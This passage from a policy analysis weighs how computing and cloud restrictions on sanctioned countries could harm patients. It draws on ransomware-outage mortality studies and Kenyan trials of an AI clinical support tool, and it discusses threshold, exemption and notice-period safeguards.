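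Nayara's statements are unreliable evidence of the damage. In its lawsuit, Nayara complained that Microsoft had suspended "critical services", but after Microsoft restored them, Nayara said that business continuity had not been disrupted. It had reason to stress the harm in court and to reassure its customers afterwards.

At the ICC, any harm to civilians would come mainly through delayed investigations and trials. The sanctions also blocked Khan's bank accounts in Britain, so even a clear delay would not show how much losing his email contributed. To measure harm to patients, a researcher would need to know which treatments a clinic postponed during an outage and what happened to those patients. Hospital outages with other causes can provide this kind of evidence.

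## How far the evidence carries over to compute and cloud access

Evidence from Iraq, Iran and other sanctioned countries applies to computing only if a computing restriction would harm people through the same channels. Whether it would depends on how much the restriction covers. A broad ban would cover all computers, software and cloud services, much as the UN's ban on exports to North Korea covers nearly all machinery. A narrow limit, like the American remote-access rule, would cover only large-scale AI computing. That rule starts at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100 chips. The table gives a rough judgement of both kinds of restriction for a poor or middle-income country.

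| Channel | Broad ban (all computers, software and cloud) | Narrow limit (large-scale AI compute) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | Likely, where exporters and tax offices use foreign software | Small, and mostly at AI companies |
| Missing goods | Likely, because scanners and pump controllers contain computers | Unlikely, because clinics rarely buy the restricted chips |
| Refused payments | Likely, because banks may avoid the whole country | Possible for cloud accounts, unlikely for medicines |
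| Stopped services | Likely within days | Possible, if suppliers also drop small customers |
| Forgone benefits | Large, and growing as care uses more software | Uncertain, and dependent on future medical AI |

### What each channel needs

A computing restriction doesn't stop foreigners from buying a country's exports, so the country loses revenue only if its exporters need the computing. Under a broad ban, a call centre that serves foreign customers with foreign software might close within a week, and a port that schedules ships with a cloud program could delay everyone's exports. A narrow limit would mainly reduce revenue for companies that train AI models or sell access to them.

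The evidence from Iraq and North Korea on shortages of goods carries over well to a broad ban, which would block computerised pump controllers unless it exempted them. A narrow limit on chips like the H100 would not block them, because pumps and scanners do not need such chips.

Whether banks refuse payments depends more on the penalties and how clear the rules are than on how many goods a government bans, as Iranian importers of exempt medicines found. But a bank handling a hospital's order for antibiotics has no obvious reason to worry about a rule on data centres. It would worry if the government also put the hospital or the hospital's bank on a sanctions list. Cloud providers are more likely to refuse small customers under a narrow limit, because they have to find out who owns each one.

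Stopping a service can hurt patients only if the supplier can turn it off and a clinic depends on it. Hospital records in the cloud meet both conditions. Restrictions can also keep people from gaining new health benefits, but only if the technology would have improved their health and their health system was ready to use it. For AI, both are still in question.

### What happens when a hospital's computers stop

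Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand money to unlock them, are the best available stand-in for a sudden cut-off. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examines what happened to patients when attackers hit American hospitals. The working-paper version, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, describes the data, which cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and are matched with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65.

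The researchers compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients whose whole stay fell in the five weeks before it. Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, so this comparison alone would exaggerate the harm. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state that were not attacked, and subtracted that difference from the one at the attacked hospitals.

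By this measure, Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.74%. That is about one more death for every 79 patients. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.4 to 2.1 points. The increase was 1.40 points when the comparison group was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduced both estimates only slightly.

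This is fairly strong evidence that a sudden loss of computers is dangerous for patients already in hospital, because a hospital cannot predict an attack and send its sickest patients elsewhere beforehand. But the working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. This may be because some patients died in hospital who would otherwise have died soon after going home. If so, the attacks caused fewer deaths than the in-hospital figure suggests.

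The attacks also show which services depend on computers. In the working paper, attacked hospitals received 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance in the first week, and their outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%. Total volume fell by 17–24% in that week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract of the published study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

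Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, which put those hospitals under strain. The American Hospital Association (2023) describes a study of a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, during which two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases. However, Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already at neighbouring hospitals. Being able to go elsewhere probably matters most in rural areas. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* reports similar falls in first-week admissions, 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones, but rural patients usually have further to travel to the next hospital.

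A cut-off by a supplier could do less harm than ransomware, because it would normally disable one company's products and leave the hospital's own machines working, and the supplier might let the hospital download its data. It could also do more harm, because a restriction can last for years, whereas attacked hospitals recovered in weeks. A national ban would also affect every hospital in the country at once, leaving no unaffected neighbour to take patients. The ransomware estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to the first days of a broad ban without notice, but a poor guide to a narrow limit, under which hospitals would keep their record systems.

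The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was closer to a supplier failure than to a ransomware attack. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Nobody was holding data for ransom, and the company wanted its customers back online, so this outage too was much shorter than a sanctions cut-off might be. Counting the hospital systems that failed that day would show how many hospitals depend on a single supplier, but finding out whether anyone was harmed would require patients' records.

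### AI in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o at several points during a visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer has to read a red warning before going on.

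*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI support tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. That meant one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

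Penda and OpenAI employees carried out most of this study, and both organisations had an interest in a good result. The reviewers also judged care from the written notes. If the tool reminded a clinician to write down a question she had already asked, the notes would improve without any change in the patient's care.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

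These raw rates are slightly misleading because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the estimated effect of the tool was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that patients got better more often, but it did not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Only six patients died, far too few to show any effect on deaths.

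The trial confirmed that the tool improved the records. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But antibiotic and malaria prescribing were about equally accurate in both groups, and clinicians diagnosed and treated high blood pressure at similar rates. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports one practical gain, lower spending on antibiotics, because clinicians with the tool chose cheaper ones.

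The effect may have been small partly because clinicians often did not fully follow good advice, a problem that more computing power would not solve. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

An average can also hide rare but important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult for its help. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. A 14-day trial in which most patients had infections could easily miss such a benefit, though one case does not show how often the tool helps.

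The tool needs very little computing. Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of the language model at four cents per patient. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so it would pay about $40 a day. Even if all of that were spent renting H100s at $2.50 an hour, it would buy 16 chip-hours, less than one chip running all day. On the same basis, a country with 100 million clinic visits a year would need about 180 chips on average. Even three times as many, for the busiest hours, would be below the 760 chips at which the American limit starts.

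A supplier could do far more damage to Penda by cutting off service than a chip shortage could. Outside companies host both the language model and the clinics' medical records online. Korom and colleagues say AI Consult can run on any suitable model, so Penda could replace GPT-4o fairly easily. Losing the record system would be much worse, because clinicians would lose their patients' histories as well as the AI's advice.

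### A country with 400,000 deaths a year

The cross-country mortality studies estimate the effects of sanctions in general, and their results may not apply to a computing restriction. In a country with 400,000 deaths a year, the 3.6% that Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to unilateral sanctions (95% range 2.3% to 4.8%) would be 14,400 deaths, with a range of 9,200 to 19,200.

This calculation makes no sense for a narrow limit, because the 3.6% stays the same however broad the restrictions are. The result would be 14,400 whether the country lost all its trade or only the right to rent 800 AI chips. A narrow limit would barely affect public revenue, essential imports or aid work, the channels that Rodríguez and colleagues mention. Children under five also made up 51% of the deaths they attribute to sanctions since 1970, and a young child's survival depends much more on food, clean water and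 basic medicines than on AI. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to new sanctions with different aims.

Estimating each channel separately is better. Suppose 60,000 of the 400,000 deaths are among children under five, and that each 1% fall in national income raises these deaths by 0.3%. That rate is assumed for the example, not taken from the studies above. Suppose also that 20,000 people are in computerised hospitals on any given day, and that losing the hospital's systems raises their risk of dying by 1.27 percentage points, as in the ransomware study. Finally, suppose that medical AI would soon prevent 0.5% of all deaths, or 2,000 a year.

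| Source of harm | Narrow limit | Deaths | Broad ban | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | Income falls by 0.1% | 18 | Income falls by 3% | 540 |
| Stopped hospital systems | Suppliers cut off 5% of patients' hospitals | 13 | Every hospital loses its systems | 254 |
| Forgone benefits of AI | A tenth of the benefit is lost | 200 | The whole benefit is lost | 2,000 |
| Total in the first year | | 231 | | 2,794 |

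The estimated income loss under the narrow limit is probably too high. If the country's economy is worth $100 billion a year, a loss of 0.1% is $100 million, enough to rent about 4,600 H100s all year. The estimate for hospital systems includes only patients who are in hospital when the systems stop, so it counts these deaths once, whereas the other two kinds of harm recur every year.

Under the narrow limit, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the benefits of AI. If medical AI prevents no deaths, which the Kenyan trial cannot rule out, the estimated total falls from 231 deaths to 31. If it prevents 2% of deaths and the limit blocks half of that benefit, the total rises to about 4,000. Doubling the assumed link between income and child deaths adds only 18. Applying the link to people of all ages would raise the deaths from lower income to only 120.

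The estimate of deaths from stopped systems under the narrow limit is sensitive to the assumption about overcompliance. The limit would not apply to hospital record systems, so all 13 of these deaths would result from suppliers cutting off more customers than they had to. If every supplier did so, the number would rise to 254, the same as under the broad ban.

The estimate for the broad ban leaves out broken scanners, unrepaired water plants and refused payments for medicine, which did much of the damage in earlier cases. It also counts only children's deaths from lower income. If income affected deaths at all ages in the same way, a 3% loss would mean 3,600 deaths instead of 540. A severe broad ban could therefore approach the 14,400 deaths in the first calculation, but only through effects that a narrow limit would mostly avoid.

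### Will health care come to depend on AI?

These numbers reflect medicine roughly as it is now. Restrictions will do more harm if clinics come to rely on AI for decisions they can no longer make without it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the law student Shivam Kumar, argues that a country without powerful chips cannot train competitive models or run AI at scale, and so cannot fully take part in a technology that is changing medicine, agriculture and public administration. In his view, a government that rations such access undermines other countries' right to development.

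Kumar's argument is stronger for running AI than for training it. Penda did not train a model and needed less than one chip to serve its patients. A country can get most of the medical benefit now available by using models that others have built. But computing per patient could rise quickly. If a future tool used 20 times as much as AI Consult, the country with 100 million visits would need about 3,650 chips on average, nearly five times the American limit. A national health service in a restricted country would then need a licence or have to split its work among several providers.

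Older chips and open-weight models give some protection, because no supplier can switch off a copy that runs on a hospital's own machine. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Engineers can compress it to four bits per parameter, or 35 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality. It then fits on one older graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

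Speed may limit how useful these substitutes are. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly. The developers found that it was awkward for clinicians to change course if advice arrived after they had explained the next steps to the patient. A model that takes a minute to answer on an old chip might be just as accurate and still have little effect on care.

Much simpler software can also greatly improve care. In 2019–20, before it used language models, Penda added rule-based reminders to its medical records. Along with other efforts to improve quality, these raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Such software can run on an ordinary computer, so a narrow limit would not affect this kind of improvement, though a broad ban could take it away.

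Clinicians may also keep some of what they learn from AI. During the 2025 study, the share of visits with an initial red warning in the AI group fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians had started to avoid the mistakes the tool flagged. If they lost access to it, they might not return to their old habits immediately. But people who train with such a tool from the beginning and never learn to work without it could struggle as soon as they lose it.

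On balance, the evidence suggests that a narrow limit would do little harm to patients over the next few years. Current medical tools need little computing power, and nobody has yet shown that they save lives in clinics like Penda's. This could change while a rule is still in force.

### Safeguards and how people might evade them

Size thresholds protect most hospitals without requiring them to apply for anything. But a company can get around a threshold by splitting a large order. If it wants 7,000 chips, it could set up ten shell companies and rent 700 through each. Counting all of a data centre's customers together towards the threshold would prevent this, but a small clinic could then lose its account.

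It would be better to add together customers' computing use only when they have the same owner or their chips work on the same task. Training one large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly, so a data centre's operator can usually tell when ten separate customers are acting as one. A company could still spread the work over several data centres, but training would be slower and harder to manage. The threshold should also rise as ordinary medical uses need more computing, unless the military uses it is meant to prevent come to need less.

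Exemptions need to cover everything a service depends on. The exemption for medicines did not help Iranian manufacturers whose European supplier would no longer sell them lactose for their tablets. Likewise, an exemption for "medical AI" would be useless to a clinic if it left out the cloud account that holds its records, the updates for its software or the bank that pays the supplier. The government could name these in the exemption and confirm in writing that banks may handle the payments.

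An exempt hospital might let someone else use its computing. Suppose a hospital rents 64 H100s and secretly lets a weapons laboratory use all of them for three months. At 40% of full speed, the chips would do about 2 × 10^23 operations, one five-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold for the most advanced models. The laboratory could still do some harmful work with that, but it could not train a leading model. A government can therefore trust small hospitals and reserve close checks for large ones. Every few months, an inspector could review what the large hospitals' chips had run, as an IBM employee did for China's weather service. The inspector would not need to see any patient's records.

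A buyer could also move money abroad with a false invoice for hospital software. Paying the supplier directly, and only after it has provided the service, would make this harder. Iraq's Oil-for-Food programme used a similar system for goods, but its delays show that the checks need to be quick.

**Notice before a cut-off** would prevent much of the harm seen in the ransomware studies, where hospitals lost their systems without warning. With a few weeks' notice, a hospital could copy its records, print medication lists and test another provider. Notice is also dangerous, because everyone else gets the same time. In 90 days, a company with 10,000 H100s could do 13 times as much training as one at the American limit.

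Notice periods can differ between customers. A government could require a data centre to cut its largest customers' computing to the threshold at once and give hospitals and other small users 90 days. It could also let all customers download their data for longer, since reading old files requires almost no AI computing. Large customers might claim to be hospitals to gain time, so eligibility for the 90 days should depend mainly on how much computing a customer uses.

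A **humanitarian checklist** would make officials look for harm before they impose a rule, which governments do not routinely do. Rodríguez and colleagues cite a model checklist for sanctions units that the AHSR project published in 2024. Officials could use a version for computing to identify which hospitals, water companies and payment systems use the restricted services, who could replace each supplier and how long that would take. They could also check whether the supplier has any reason to keep serving small customers. They would also need health data from before the rule took effect, perhaps collected with a tool such as SHAMS.

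Both sides could abuse this process. The restricted government might exaggerate its hospitals' dependence on foreign AI to win a wider exemption, much as Iraq's government seems to have inflated child deaths. The government imposing the rule might fill in the form after it had decided. An outside body could check a sample of the answers against suppliers' customer lists and hospitals' records.

Affected countries also need a way to object once a rule is in force. Kumar points out that a country the United States places in a restricted group has no international forum to contest the decision and no right to an explanation. He wants governments to publish their criteria and offer some form of review. Published criteria would also show smugglers what officials look for. This risk is small for rules about hospitals, because a rule can state how many chips a clinic may use without revealing how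 investigators trace a shell company.
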